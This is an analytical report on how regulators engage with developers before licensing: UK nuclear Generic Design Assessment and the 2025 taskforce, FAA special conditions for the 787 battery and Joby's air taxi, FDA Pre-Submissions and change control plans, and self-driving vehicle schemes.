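In February 2025 the British government announced a Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce to speed up the approval of reactor designs and simplify developers' dealings with regulators. John Fingleton, a former head of the Office of Fair Trading, led it. Its final report, published that November, called for a "radical reset" and made 47 recommendations, according to World Nuclear News' *UK nuclear regulators set out plans to implement reforms* (2026). The Taskforce said the system was fragmented, and that excessive caution and attention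 to process added cost without a matching gain in safety. It proposed a Commission for Nuclear Regulation to bring decisions together.

The EPR case partly supports this criticism. The companies and ONR agreed on changes when the cost looked manageable, but the cost grew and nobody formally reassessed whether the benefit still justified it. However, Finland required a similar backup, and metal insulation was already common in other modern reactors, so these demands were not unique to Britain.

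The government accepted all 47 recommendations and expects to complete the reforms by the end of 2027, if legislation can be passed in time. In its reply to ministers, ONR pointed to revised guidance on safety cases, a more flexible GDA and a new group to settle disagreements between regulators earlier. It supports the proposed commission and has promised to become less risk-averse while keeping safety paramount. The Environment Agency also backed the aims, but warned that it would need enough nuclear specialists to carry out the reforms alongside its existing work.

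Britain and the United States had already set a target in September 2025 of reviewing reactor designs within two years. Every full GDA so far has taken more than twice that. The regulators hope to save time by accepting more of each other's work, and the BWRX-300 review offers some encouragement. ONR completed the review's two steps in about two years, with help from the NRC and the Canadian regulator, which shared a detailed review of the reactor's shutdown systems. But those steps didn't include the detailed assessment, the longest part of a full GDA. ONR also can't rely on another regulator's work until that work has been done, and it was the first to reach a formal judgement on Holtec's design.

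Progress on the wider reforms has been slow. Wangmo (2026), in *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul*, reported an analysis by the Centre for British Progress, a think tank, that found significant progress on only 10 of the 47 recommendations. ONR has meanwhile published a policy on how inspectors use "relevant good practice", the established standards and methods against which they compare a design. The policy describes this as a regulatory concept that the law does not prescribe. In cases like the EPR's insulation, where inspectors pointed to what other reactors already did, a developer may therefore still argue that a different solution is good enough.

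### The missing comparison

Nobody has built a power reactor in Britain since 2007 without putting the design through GDA. The process is voluntary, but ONR expects developers of new plants to ask for it, so there are no similar projects that skipped it to compare with. The designs that finished GDA also had backers willing to pay for years of work, so they are a poor sample of all the designs developers might have proposed.

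Olkiluoto 3 in Finland and Flamanville 3 in France both started up more than a decade late without going through Britain's Generic Design Assessment (GDA), so GDA cannot be the only reason that EPRs overrun. Two EPRs at Taishan in China took much less time to build. Comparing the costs of these plants with those of Hinkley Point C does not isolate the effect of an early design review, because the plants differ in their workforces, suppliers, sites and regulators, and Hinkley Point C could draw on the experience of the earlier ones.

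It is hard to say what would have happened to the EPR without GDA. ONR might have demanded the hardwired backup during site licensing, when it would have cost more to add, or EDF might have copied the Finnish design unprompted. EDF's newer French design, the EPR2, also minimises fibrous insulation. The British review may have improved later reactors, or the industry may have been moving away from the material anyway.

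The safety benefit is even harder to measure. The backup matters most if the software systems fail together during an accident, which may never happen in the plant's lifetime. Even a perfect operating record at Hinkley Point C would not show whether the backup was necessary.

Rolls-Royce SMR and its customer could more easily avoid a similar dispute over numbers at Wylfa by recording who asked for each design change, why, and what it cost, starting while the design is still under assessment. For Hinkley Point C, ONR had to ask EDF for the main groups of changes 12 years after GDA ended, and still could not trace most of the 7,000 changes.

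## How does the FAA write rules for an aircraft its rules did not foresee?

British inspectors can judge an unfamiliar reactor against general principles. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) relies more on detailed airworthiness standards. It fills gaps in those standards with special conditions, usually before the aircraft's design is finished.

Most of this work happens after the developer has applied for a type certificate, the licence for an aircraft design. It therefore falls outside the strict definition of pre-licensing engagement, but it serves the same purpose because developers apply so early. Boeing applied for a certificate for its 787 airliner in March 2003, a year before the programme began, and received it in August 2011. These dates come from *Auxiliary Power Unit Battery Fire* (2014), a report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates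 transport accidents in the United States.

### Special conditions and issue papers

An aircraft's certification basis is the list of requirements that its developer must show it meets. The list starts from the published standards for that kind of aircraft, normally the versions in force when the developer applied. Under the regulation 14 CFR 21.16, the FAA adds special conditions if it finds the standards inadequate or inappropriate because of a "novel or unusual design feature". These conditions must establish a level of safety equivalent to that of the existing standards. To write them, FAA engineers need some idea of how the new feature could fail, often before anyone has flown it.

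The FAA and the developer use an issue paper to work out which rules the aircraft must meet. In it, the FAA reviews whether the existing rules are adequate, develops any special conditions it wants to propose, and tracks open technical and legal questions. The developer participates fully at this stage. The FAA then publishes the proposed conditions, considers public comments and publishes a final version, which becomes part of the certification basis. The conditions apply only to that model and to any later model on the same certificate that has the same novel feature.

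The tests and analyses that a developer uses to show that it meets each requirement are called its means of compliance. The developer proposes them in a certification plan for the FAA to approve. For example, if a special condition prohibits a battery from overheating uncontrollably, the means of compliance specify which test counts as proof, at what temperature engineers must run it, and how many times they must repeat it. The 787's battery condition was sound, but the tests and analyses used to show compliance with it were weak.

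### Nine conditions for a battery

In September 2004 Boeing told the FAA that it planned to use two large lithium-ion batteries on the 787. The main battery powers some of the electrical equipment, and an identical one starts the auxiliary power unit, a small engine in the tail. Nobody had yet certified a large airliner with permanently installed, rechargeable batteries of this type.

The FAA's battery standards dated from 1965, with additions in the late 1970s after nickel-cadmium batteries caused a series of fires. Lithium-ion batteries brought new dangers. They are more prone to thermal runaway, in which a cell's own heat drives reactions that produce still more heat, and some types contain a flammable liquid electrolyte.

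The FAA wrote an issue paper in March 2006, published its proposal in April 2007 and issued the final conditions that September, three years after Boeing first approached the agency. The table summarises the nine requirements in the FAA's *Special Conditions* (2007).

| Condition | What it required |
|---|---|
| 1 | Safe cell temperatures and pressures during any foreseeable charging or discharging, and during all but extremely remote failures of the charging or monitoring system |
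| 2 | A design that rules out self-sustaining, uncontrolled rises in temperature or pressure |
| 3 | No hazardous build-up of explosive or toxic gases in the aircraft |
| 4 | Compliance with the existing fire rules for flammable fluids, which the FAA had not previously applied to airliner batteries |
| 5 | No serious damage to nearby structure or systems from corrosive leaks |
| 6 | Protection of structure and essential systems from the most heat a short circuit could produce, in the battery or in a single cell |
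| 7 | Automatic control of charging, with a warning and a cut-off if the battery overheats or fails |
| 8 | A warning to the crew when a battery needed for safety has too little charge for departure |
| 9 | Maintenance instructions for checking capacity and storing spare batteries |

Only the Air Line Pilots Association, a pilots' union, commented on the proposal. It asked the FAA to ensure that the design kept battery gases out of the cabin. It also asked that the crew have a way to put out a battery fire, though it later stressed that preventing fires mattered more. The FAA replied that condition 3 already limited gases to safe quantities throughout the aircraft and that the conditions as a whole were meant to prevent fires. It issued all nine conditions as proposed.

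By then Boeing and the FAA had already settled much of how the company would show compliance. According to Boeing, the FAA approved a revised certification plan in January 2007 and let the company begin the work it described, three months before the public saw the proposed conditions. Boeing had to keep the plan up to date, but the companies involved had already run the most important test.

### One nail test

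Boeing hired the French company Thales to design the 787's power conversion system, and Thales hired the Japanese manufacturer GS Yuasa to design and make the batteries. In its safety assessment, Boeing classed the venting of smoke and fire from a battery as catastrophic, which meant it had to happen less than once in a billion flight hours. It classed smoke without fire as hazardous, a less severe category with a limit of once in 10 million flight hours.

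Boeing concluded that only overcharging could cause a fire, and it required strong protection against overcharging. It accepted that a short circuit inside a battery cell could make it vent smoke, but assumed that the cell would not catch fire or set off the cells next to it.

The assumption rested largely on a test in November 2006, when GS Yuasa drove a steel nail into one cell of a fully charged battery to cause a short circuit. The cell vented, and the cells next to it grew warmer but did not vent. The companies told the NTSB that they had run other nail tests on whole batteries, but had no records of them. For the 2006 test, GS Yuasa used a preproduction battery without the electrical grounding it would have on the aircraft, and ran the test at a typical temperature for the equipment bay, which Boeing put at 10 to 15°C, although the battery's maximum operating temperature was 70°C.

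To estimate how often a cell would vent, the companies looked at about 14,000 industrial lithium-ion cells that GS Yuasa had made to a similar design. None had failed, and Boeing used this record to calculate a rate of about one venting in 10 million flight hours. The NTSB found no documented comparison between the working conditions of the industrial cells and those on an airliner, where factors such as altitude changes put extra stress on a battery.

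Two accidents during development gave the companies reason to reexamine the battery's risks. In November 2006 a development battery caught fire while charging at the charger manufacturer, and in July 2009 a cell vented during a test of the whole electrical system. The FAA knew about both accidents. Investigators suspected an internal short circuit each time. After each accident the companies changed the battery system to prevent improper charging, in line with their view that overcharging was the main danger.

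### Two failures in nine days

On 7 January 2013, cleaners found smoke in the cabin of a Japan Airlines 787 parked at Boston. A short circuit in one cell of the auxiliary power unit's battery had started a thermal runaway that spread to the other seven cells. Nine days later, an All Nippon Airways 787 made an emergency landing in Japan after its main battery failed. The FAA grounded US-registered 787s the same day, and other countries followed.

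The world's 787s had flown for fewer than 52,000 hours in total, so cells had vented about once every 26,000 hours, nearly 400 times the rate Boeing had predicted. Two events are too few to establish the true rate, but if Boeing's figure had been right, the chance of seeing two or more in that time would have been well under 1 in 10,000.

Later tests showed that a single nail test could mislead. When engineers working for the NTSB pierced one cell of an ungrounded battery at 70°C, every other cell went into thermal runaway. In a grounded battery at about the temperature of the equipment bay, only the pierced cell vented. Japanese investigators tested three batteries, and the runaway spread in two of them, including one at only 30°C. The outcome varied with temperature and electrical connections, so the companies needed to repeat the test under the worst conditions the battery could meet in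 service.

The NTSB never established what caused the short circuit in Boston, because the heat had destroyed too much of the evidence. It found that GS Yuasa's production process could leave wrinkles or debris inside a cell, and either might have caused it. Boeing's redesign did not depend on knowing the cause. The company added insulation between the cells, put each battery in a sealed steel enclosure, and fitted a duct to carry heat and gases out of the aircraft. The duct also kept the gases out of the cabin, as the pilots' union had asked in 2007. The FAA let the aircraft fly again in April 2013.

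### How the assumption survived review

The special conditions already covered this kind of failure. Condition 2 prohibited thermal runaway, and condition 6 mentioned short circuits in individual cells. But Boeing's safety assessment did not state or justify its assumption that a failure would stay within one cell, which made the assumption hard for a reviewer to challenge.

Some of the reviewers were Boeing employees whom the FAA had authorised to act on its behalf, a practice that drew far more criticism after the 737 MAX crashes. The FAA's own engineers missed the problem too. Boeing and the FAA also failed to catch it in their monthly meetings while planning and carrying out the certification, and the minutes available to the NTSB do not mention the assumption.

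The NTSB also found that no document connected each special condition to the relevant hazards, assumptions and tests. Anyone drawing up such a document for condition 2 would probably have noticed that Boeing planned no certification test in which a cell went into thermal runaway. The NTSB held Boeing responsible for not designing against the worst effects of a short circuit, and the FAA for not noticing the omission.

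The NTSB recommended that the FAA require developers to discuss their key safety assumptions at planning meetings whenever a design involves special conditions. It also recommended that a panel of independent experts advise on new technology as early as possible in a certification programme. Such a panel could catch a mistaken belief that the regulator and developer share, which better paperwork would not fix.

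A joint FAA and Boeing team was more positive, reporting in March 2014 that the 787 "was soundly designed" and that both organisations had effective ways to find and correct problems before and after certification. But the team was judging its own organisations, which had corrected this problem only after two batteries failed in service.

The FAA wrote conditions broad enough to prohibit what happened, but it accepted evidence based on a narrower idea of how the battery could fail. An early requirement is only as reliable as the assumptions about failure used to show compliance, unless the developer must also limit the damage if those assumptions are wrong. Draft FAA guidance that Boeing was already using recommended this approach, advising developers who could not fully justify a critical assumption to build extra caution into the analysis or the design. The steel enclosure added that caution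 to the design, but several years late.

### Joby and the special-class route

Special conditions work well when most of the ordinary standards still fit, as they did for the 787. The FAA can treat an aircraft that fits no existing category as a special class under 14 CFR 21.17(b). It then assembles a complete certification basis from suitable parts of the standards for airplanes, rotorcraft, engines and propellers, and writes new criteria to fill the gaps. It has used this route for some pilotless aircraft.

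The Californian company Joby Aviation applied in November 2018 to certify an electric air taxi for a pilot and four passengers. Its six propellers lift it like a helicopter, then tilt forward so it can cruise on its wings like an airplane. In 2020 the FAA and Joby agreed on a certification basis that treated the aircraft as a small airplane subject to special conditions.

In spring 2022 the FAA moved aircraft of this kind to the special-class route. It now classed Joby's design as a powered-lift, the legal term for an aircraft that takes off vertically under engine power and cruises on wings. The FAA had no airworthiness standards for powered-lift. Joby's application had also passed its three-year time limit, and the extension moved the date of its certification basis to June 2022. More than three years of contact with the FAA had not protected Joby from a change in the basic category of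 its aircraft.

The FAA proposed criteria for the aircraft in November 2022 and published the final version, *Airworthiness Criteria* (2024), in March 2024. This time 46 commenters responded, including Joby's competitors, such as Archer and Volocopter, and aviation regulators from Europe, Canada, Brazil, China and Japan. These commenters knew the technology well, and many of their comments led to changes.

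The most instructive change was the FAA's replacement of the phrase "loss of thrust", which it had carried over from older standards. In a conventional aircraft, the phrase refers to an engine stopping completely. Joby's six engines work together under a computerised control system, so one of them might also produce too much thrust, or stick at the wrong angle and push in the wrong direction. After commenters asked what the phrase meant, the FAA concluded that it was inadequate for this design and, before certification, defined a "critical change of thrust" that covers both the amount and the direction.

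Several commenters also wanted a higher safety target. The FAA responded with two levels of approval. Only the higher level, which is optional, requires that the aircraft be able to reach its planned destination or an alternative landing site after any failure that is not extremely improbable. At both levels, if the aircraft can no longer produce enough thrust to keep flying safely, the pilot must still be able to steer it to an emergency landing that protects the occupants from serious injury. The FAA compares this to an airplane's ability to glide or a helicopter's ability to descend with its rotor turning freely. Some commenters wanted the FAA to simply adopt the European rules for such aircraft. It refused, though its two levels resemble the European ones.

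Many of the final criteria state a required result but leave the method open, and the FAA had not accepted any industry standards for showing that a powered-lift aircraft complies. The FAA and Joby therefore have to use issue papers to agree on how Joby will show compliance. The 787 battery shows how important this step can be.

Joby's certification has also taken longer than the company forecast. Joby Aviation's *Joby Begins Power-On Testing of First Conforming Aircraft* (2025) announced that the company had switched on the first aircraft built for FAA pilots' evaluation flights and expected flight testing to start in 2026. In February 2026, Joby reported a record 18-point rise in the FAA's progress on the fourth stage of certification in *Joby Reports Fourth Quarter 2025 Financial Results*. By mid-2026, Joby still had "a finite amount of work" to complete before flight tests could count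 towards certification, according to Aviation Week's *Joby ‘On Track’ For Commercial Flights By Year-End*.

In November 2026 Joby put off its first passenger flights to 2027. According to *Joby, Archer Push Initial Passenger Operations to 2027* (Ryan, 2026), Joby expected to spend the first half of that year training FAA pilots and doing more of its own flight tests before FAA pilots began their evaluation. Eight years after applying, Joby has not announced a date for its type certificate. The change of certification route may have contributed to the delay, but so may the ordinary difficulty of finishing a new aircraft, and the dates alone don't show how much either did.

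### From one developer's rules to the next

Later developers can benefit from the FAA's work with the first. In May 2024, ZeroAvia applied to certify an electric engine, the ZA601. The FAA's engine standards date back to 1965 and assume that an engine burns fuel. To write conditions for the ZA601, the FAA drew on a 2018 industry standard, its earlier conditions for magniX's electric engines, and information about ZeroAvia's design (FAA, *Special Conditions*, 2026).

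Some of the ZeroAvia conditions, such as those on fire protection and the durability of materials, extend an old requirement to a new kind of engine. Others address failures that happen differently in an electric engine. Electric current controls a motor's rotor directly, whereas expanding gas drives a turbine's, so the motor responds faster and can overspeed for different reasons. The FAA therefore wrote a separate condition requiring ZeroAvia to show that overspeed cannot burst the rotor or cause other hazardous damage. Another condition requires protection against electrical arcs in the high-voltage wiring, because arcs can start a fire.

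Much of the wording also appears in the FAA's *Special Conditions* (2024) for a BETA Technologies electric engine. BETA waited almost three years from application to final conditions, and ZeroAvia waited less than two. Reusing earlier work probably saved time, though two engines are too few to establish a trend. A newcomer can also read the published conditions before applying and design its engine to meet them.

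Reuse could carry anything that the FAA and magniX overlooked into the conditions for every later engine. The FAA can catch such gaps through public comment and information about the new design. For instance, it changed some of BETA's conditions after receiving comments.

In July 2025, the FAA moved from case-by-case criteria towards general guidance for powered-lift aircraft by issuing Advisory Circular 21.17-4. The circular sets out criteria that developers of small, battery-powered aircraft can use as the starting point for a certification basis, which reduces the need to write a full set for each design. The guidance is not binding, and the FAA can still add requirements for features the circular does not cover. It came more than six years after Joby applied and 16 months after the FAA finished Joby's own criteria.

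## What do medical device makers get from asking the FDA early?

Boeing had a sound requirement for the 787's battery but weak evidence that the battery met it. Medical device developers can ask the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about the evidence they plan to collect. They send a Pre-Submission, a set of written questions about a future application. The FDA answers in writing and, if the developer wants, at a meeting.

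The FDA started this service in 1995 as the Pre-IDE programme. An IDE, or investigational device exemption, lets a company test an unapproved device on patients. According to *Companion Diagnostics for Targeted Cancer Drugs*, the FDA introduced the name Pre-Submission in guidance that it drafted in 2012 and finalised in 2014. Pre-Submissions are now one type of Q-Submission, a category that also includes requests to discuss objections the FDA has already raised to an application, and meetings where a company simply presents a new technology. The FDA's *Requests for Feedback and Meetings for Medical Device Submissions*, issued as final guidance in May 2025, sets out the current procedure.

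### Good and poor questions

Any company that plans to apply for permission to sell a device, or to test one on patients, can send the FDA a Pre-Submission. The company must describe the device, state its purpose in writing, ask specific questions and say which application it intends to make. Asking is voluntary and has so far been free, whereas reactor developers in Britain pay for the inspectors' time. The FDA estimates that a company spends an average of 137 hours preparing a Q-Submission.

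The most useful questions are about whether a company's proposal is acceptable. In one of the FDA's examples, a company makes several sizes of dialyser, the filter that cleans a kidney patient's blood. It proposes to test how the body tolerates the materials using only the largest size, and asks whether that is an adequate worst case. Reviewers can agree, or they can explain why another size might be riskier, in which case the company can change its plan before paying for the tests.

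A poor question is "What should my clinical study design be?" The FDA says it lacks the resources to design studies for companies. It also declines to predict whether an application will succeed or to review finished data before the company applies. British nuclear inspectors set similar limits on the help they give.

The FDA finds its advice most effective before a company carries out its tests, but warns that questions about testing may be premature if the company still expects to change the technology. The answers also depend on one another. A device for home use may need different tests from one for hospitals, so the company should settle the intended use before asking about test plans. The company faces a manageable form of the Collingridge dilemma, because it can ask about each decision shortly before making it.

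The FDA advises companies to cover no more than three or four substantial topics and seven to ten questions at a time. It also prefers to handle one Q-Submission per device at a time, since its answer to one may change its answer to another.

### From question to minutes

The timetable below starts when the FDA receives a complete request.

| Time | Step |
|---|---|
| By day 15 | Staff check the request and tell the company whether they accept it |
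| By day 30 | Both sides agree on a meeting date, if the company asked for a meeting |
| By day 70, and at least five days before any meeting | The FDA emails its written answers |
| Usually days 70 to 75 | They hold a meeting, normally limited to one hour |
| Within 15 days of the meeting | The company sends draft minutes |
| Within a further 30 days | The FDA returns any corrections |

The FDA sends its written answers before the meeting, so the company can cancel if they are enough, or spend the hour on the answers it disputes. Reviewers do not expect to comment on new information the company brings to the meeting, since they have had no time to study it.

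The company writes the minutes, but the FDA decides their final content. If the two sides disagree about them, they hold a call, and the FDA then records either a resolution or the remaining disagreement. The minutes should list the main decisions and agreements, and who will do what next. In this format, a company that asks whether its worst-case test is adequate has to state what it believes the worst case is, though this would not guarantee that someone raises a crucial assumption like Boeing's about the 787 battery.

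The whole process takes longer than seventy days. The drug company Novartis sought advice on a study of patients' preferences about devices for use under the skin. According to *Designing a Patient Preference Study on Subcutaneous Medical Devices*, the process took about six months from first contact to final advice, including the time to prepare the briefing documents. Novartis held two informal calls with the FDA before making the formal request, partly to find out which officials to ask. It was still very early in developing the device, so a wait of a few months probably did it less harm than it would have done to a company waiting to start a trial.

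The public sees little of this, because the FDA keeps even the existence of a Q-Submission confidential, within the limits of disclosure law. Anyone can request the minutes and other records under the Freedom of Information Act, but the FDA can withhold material that the Act exempts. Britain's Generic Design Assessment is much more open. Confidentiality lets a device maker discuss an unsolved problem without alerting competitors, but it also makes the advice hard for outsiders to judge. Private contact can later become controversial, as it did over the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab.

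### How far the FDA stands by its advice

The FDA's answers are not binding, but the agency says it intends to keep to them if the later application matches what the company described. It may change its advice if the company alters the device or its intended use, or if new science or a change in medical practice raises an important safety or effectiveness issue. In that case, staff must document the reason and get a manager's agreement. If a company has not started a study within a year of receiving advice on its design, the FDA recommends checking that the advice still applies.

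This commitment is firmer than the one a company gets from a British preliminary design review, but weaker than the one the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission makes when it approves a topical report. It covers only what the company asked about. If a company sends a full description of its device but asks only about sterilisation, reviewers may not mention a flaw in the software, and can still object to it when the company applies. The company does not have to follow the advice, but the FDA expects it to explain why it chose another approach.

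Device makers may soon be able to challenge the FDA when it reverses its advice. Every five years, the FDA and the device industry negotiate the fees companies pay and the targets the agency must meet in return. The current agreement runs to September 2027. The draft of the next one would let a company request a supervisor's review within 60 days if new advice contradicts earlier advice, according to Innolitics' *MDUFA VI vs. MDUFA V* (2026), an analysis by a consultancy for makers of medical software.

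### Rising demand and the 2025 staff cuts

The number of Pre-Submissions companies send to the FDA has grown by a third in five years. According to FDA's *Performance Report to Congress Medical Device User Fee Amendments FY 2025*, companies sent 3,383 in the fiscal year ending September 2020. The number dipped to about 3,200 in each of the next two years, then rose to 3,911, 4,202 and 4,502 in fiscal 2023, 2024 and 2025. The pandemic makes the comparison less exact, because the FDA moved staff to COVID-19 work and closed some requests without answering them, and its count leaves out the closed requests that companies later sent again.

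The FDA has answered most Pre-Submissions on time. For fiscal 2024, it met the deadline for 99% of them, against an agreed target of 80%. For fiscal 2025, the target was 90%, and by the end of September 2025 the FDA had met the deadline for 97% of those already due.

The FDA did less well on a target it shares with industry, the average total time to decide a 510(k) application. Companies usually file a 510(k) for a device that resembles one already on the market, and they must show that the two are substantially equivalent. The FDA made 99% of its decisions on fiscal 2024 applications within 90 days, counting only its own working time. But the average total time, which includes the time companies took to answer its objections, was 139 days against a target of 124. The agency attributed the miss to applications on hold while companies prepared their answers.

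The government cut thousands of FDA staff in 2025. It is unclear how many of them worked on devices, because the agency had not given the trade publication MedTech Dive a headcount for its device centre despite a Freedom of Information request. Former leaders of the centre told MedTech Dive that the remaining employees had large workloads and little support. Because of a federal hiring freeze, the centre's review programme hired 79 of the 83 new staff it had planned for fiscal 2025.

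Reviews have since become slower. MedTech Dive cites a report by the investment firm BTIG, which found that 510(k) clearances took about 156 days on average in the first half of 2026, longer than in 2025. The cuts are a plausible cause, but applications also rose in fiscal 2025, and the total includes companies' own delays. BTIG may also calculate its average differently from the FDA, so the rise from 139 to 156 days is not a reliable measure of the slowdown. The on-time rate for Pre-Submissions had slipped only from 99% to 97% by September 2025, but that rate doesn't measure how careful the FDA's answers were.

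The FDA has proposed in the Federal Register (2026) that companies pay a fee for an initial Pre-Submission and get a credit towards the fee for a later related application. Congress would have to pass legislation for the Pre-Submission fee. The FDA would also answer narrow follow-up questions within 45 days instead of 70. Innolitics reports that these follow-ups would be free but limited to one topic and about ten pages.

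The fee should discourage careless requests, and the credit leaves a company that goes on to apply with little loss. But a small company that asks early and learns that its idea will not work would get nothing back. The FDA does have reason to limit demand. It proposes to keep its 70-day target for up to 5,000 Pre-Submissions a year. If requests kept growing at the latest rate of 7%, they would exceed 5,000 in fiscal 2027, before the new agreement began.

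### Does asking early improve the application?

Meeting a 70-day deadline does not show that the advice was useful. The FDA says only that early interaction "may" improve applications and shorten reviews. No published study seems to compare review times or success rates for similar devices with and without a Pre-Submission.

Many applications still arrive with gaps, even though the FDA's advice service is popular. According to the FDA's report to Congress, by the end of September 2025 reviewers had completed their first substantial check of 2,989 of that year's 510(k) applications and asked for additional information on 1,976, about two thirds. For premarket approval, the more demanding route for the highest-risk devices, and for major extensions of existing approvals, the FDA sent letters listing major deficiencies in 43 of 58 cases, about three quarters. The figures do not separate companies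 that had asked for advice from those that had not, and the gaps might be larger without the service.

Even a simple comparison of the two groups would be misleading because companies choose whether to ask, a problem known as selection bias. Suppose that half of all companies prepare well and get a decision in 120 days on average, while the rest wait 160. If 80% of the well-prepared companies send a Pre-Submission and only 20% of the others do, those that asked will average 128 days and those that did not, 152. The programme would appear to save 24 days even if the FDA's answers had changed nothing.

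The bias could also work in the opposite direction and make a useful programme look harmful. A company with an unusual device has more reason to ask for advice than one copying a familiar product, and its application will probably take longer whatever advice it gets.

Counting applications also misses companies that drop out after a Pre-Submission, though persuading a company to abandon a device that would have failed could be a Pre-Submission's most valuable result. Even when a company does apply, the FDA's records link the application to an earlier Pre-Submission only if the company mentions it in the covering letter. The agency warns that it may otherwise leave the device out of any analysis of the programme's effectiveness.

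The requests that the FDA closed without an answer during the pandemic might offer a fairer test. The companies that made them had all chosen to ask, so researchers could compare them with companies that asked about similar devices and got advice. This would work only if the FDA closed the requests because its reviewers were busy, not because the requests were weak. Researchers would also have to account for companies that asked again later. The proposed fee could provide another test if it deters some companies that would otherwise have asked.

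In December 2024 the FDA hired an outside contractor to assess how it manages reviews. The assessment includes an audit of Pre-Submissions, and the audit could not begin before October 2025. It could show whether reviewers give clear and consistent advice, but it would need a fair comparison group to establish whether the advice improves applications.

The FDA is also trying more intensive contact in a pilot called the Total Product Life Cycle Advisory Program, which had enrolled 101 devices by the end of fiscal 2025. Developers of these devices can ask for a call at short notice, and that year the agency held the call within 14 days for 97% of requests. The FDA chose the participants partly according to which of its offices had enough staff and expertise, so a good result might not carry over to the thousands of companies that send ordinary Pre-Submissions.

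### Approving changes in advance

A Pre-Submission helps a company prepare an application for a device as it will be on the day of approval. But the developer of software that learns from data may retrain it on new examples and sell a different version a few months later. Normally, a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness needs a new application or a supplement to the old one. A developer that wants to update its software frequently would spend much of its time preparing applications.

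In 2022, Congress added section 515C to the law on medical devices. This section allows the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The developer can then make the changes described in the plan without applying again, as long as it follows the plan. The section covers all kinds of devices, but such plans are especially useful for AI.

The FDA had already tried the idea in February 2020, when it authorised Caption Guidance, AI software that guides nurses and other non-specialists in taking ultrasound images of the heart, together with a plan for future changes. The agency now expects such a plan for an AI-enabled device to have three parts. The examples below show how these parts could apply to similar software, and are not the terms of Caption Guidance's own plan.

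**Description of modifications.** The developer lists the specific changes it intends to make. It might propose to retrain the software on more images to improve its instructions, or to make it work with another model of ultrasound probe. A proposal to "improve the algorithm" would be too vague to assess. Adding the ability to diagnose heart disease from the images would give the software a new medical use, so the developer would normally need a separate application.

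The **modification protocol** sets out how the developer will make and test each change. It covers where the new images will come from, how the developer will keep test images separate from training images, and what result the new version must achieve. For example, nurses might scan a set number of patients with the new version. Cardiologists who do not know which version produced the images might then have to judge at least 90% of them good enough for diagnosis. If the new version falls short, the developer cannot release it under the plan. The protocol also explains how the developer will install updates, inform users and monitor performance afterwards.

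In the **impact assessment**, the developer weighs the benefits and risks of each change, and of all the changes together. Retraining might improve the average image while making the software worse for patients with obesity, whose hearts are harder to image. The developer would have to explain how its tests would reveal this. It might require a minimum result for each group of patients as well as for all patients combined.

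Under section 515C, the FDA may also require labelling that users need as the device changes, notification if the device does not work as intended under the plan, and performance requirements for the changes. The FDA strongly recommends discussing a draft plan in a Pre-Submission. *Predetermined Change Control Plans*, an article on principles for such plans, suggests using these talks to settle doubts about the proposed changes and about automatic updates. If the plan poorly defines which changes it allows, it could cover none of the updates the developer later wants to make.

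The FDA can approve changes it has not yet seen because the device has a stated medical use, its performance on that use is measurable, and the developer fixes the limits beforehand. In the ultrasound example, the software has one use, cardiologists can judge how well it performs, and the developer commits to a passing score before it knows how the new version will do. Without the stated use, reviewers would not know what to measure. If the developer could choose the passing score afterwards, it could pick one the new version had already reached.

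Even a precise limit protects patients only from failures the tests can detect. An AI update could pass on the patients in the test set and then fail on a group the set left out, just as the 787 battery passed its nail test and later failed in service. Monitoring after release can catch some of these failures, but only after they have affected patients.

Generative AI will make such plans harder to write. A program that answers doctors' questions in free text can receive endlessly varied requests, so no test set covers them all. Innolitics advises developers of such devices to offer thorough monitoring after release in exchange for providing less evidence beforehand, which would also benefit its clients. The draft agreement for 2028 to 2032 commits the FDA to building expertise in generative AI and in AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, and to discussing change control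 plans with industry at least once a year. Some proposals would extend FDA-style approval to general-purpose AI models, which have no single stated use to test against.

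## How has early engagement worked for vehicles and aircraft that steer themselves?

A self-driving car, like a medical device, has a single stated use, but nobody can list everything it will meet on the road. Amazon's American robotaxi company, Zoox, recently had to recall its software over a problem with heavy smoke, according to Transport Topics' *Amazon’s Zoox gets green light to deploy 5,000 robotaxis*. A reviewer might have thought to ask about smoke, but would still have missed other cases.

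Developers also train much of the software on recorded driving instead of writing it line by line, so an inspector may find no written rule for a situation such as a pedestrian lying in the road. Developers keep sending new versions to cars already in service, so the software on the road may soon differ from the software a regulator examined.

Regulators have mostly granted permission in stages. The developer first operates a few vehicles under tight limits, and the regulator relaxes them as evidence accumulates. The table compares the main schemes as of late 2026.

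| Scheme | When the regulator first sees the system | What it can demand before driverless service |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, pilots | In talks before the application | A safety case, an audit of the company, spot tests and, for taxis, local consent |
| US federal government | Often after launch, but earlier if the vehicle lacks required equipment | Nothing in advance if the vehicle meets existing standards; otherwise, a case for an exemption |
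| California | Before tests on public roads with a safety driver | A separate permit for each stage, based largely on the developer's own records and certifications |

### Britain

Britain is building the most thorough of these schemes but has the least experience of running one. Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the transport secretary may authorise a vehicle that can travel safely and legally without anyone controlling it or watching the road in case they need to step in. The assessment depends on place and conditions, so a car could pass for motorways but fail for city streets. Each authorised vehicle must have a named company responsible for it, from which the transport secretary can demand information. The transport secretary can also suspend an authorisation on suspicion while officials investigate.

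The Act sets the standard of a "careful and competent" human driver. *Automated vehicles* (2026), the government's consultation on draft safety principles, proposes to judge this by behaviour, such as whether the vehicle anticipates hazards and obeys traffic rules. Two government agencies have already adapted the framework that driving examiners use for people. I think judging by behaviour is sensible, but it is less informative for a machine than for a person. An examiner who watches a person drive well for forty minutes can assume that the person also knows not to follow a fire engine into a burning street, whereas software that passes the same test might still do so.

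The full scheme should start in late 2027. Until then, developers can apply to run driverless pilots under the Department for Transport's *Self-driving vehicle pilot scheme* (2026). The department expects "significant pre-engagement" before any application, starting with questions about the vehicle, its software and the company's commercial plans. Officials then make a preliminary assessment, which may include a demonstration, before accepting the application for full review.

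In the review, assessors audit how the company develops and manages its system, examine the evidence in its safety case, and check that evidence with spot tests on roads, on tracks and in simulation. If they approve the pilot, the company must report serious incidents within 24 hours and give notice of certain software and hardware changes before making them. Officials decide case by case which changes require notice. This arrangement is looser than the FDA's change control plans for medical devices, but it lets officials examine changes that nobody had planned.

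A taxi-like service also needs a passenger permit, which the government can issue only if the local licensing authority consents. Permits last up to five years and are free for now, according to Digital Policy Alert. Developers have been able to apply since 15 May 2026, but by early September none had completed even the first stage in London (Popa, 2026, *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*).

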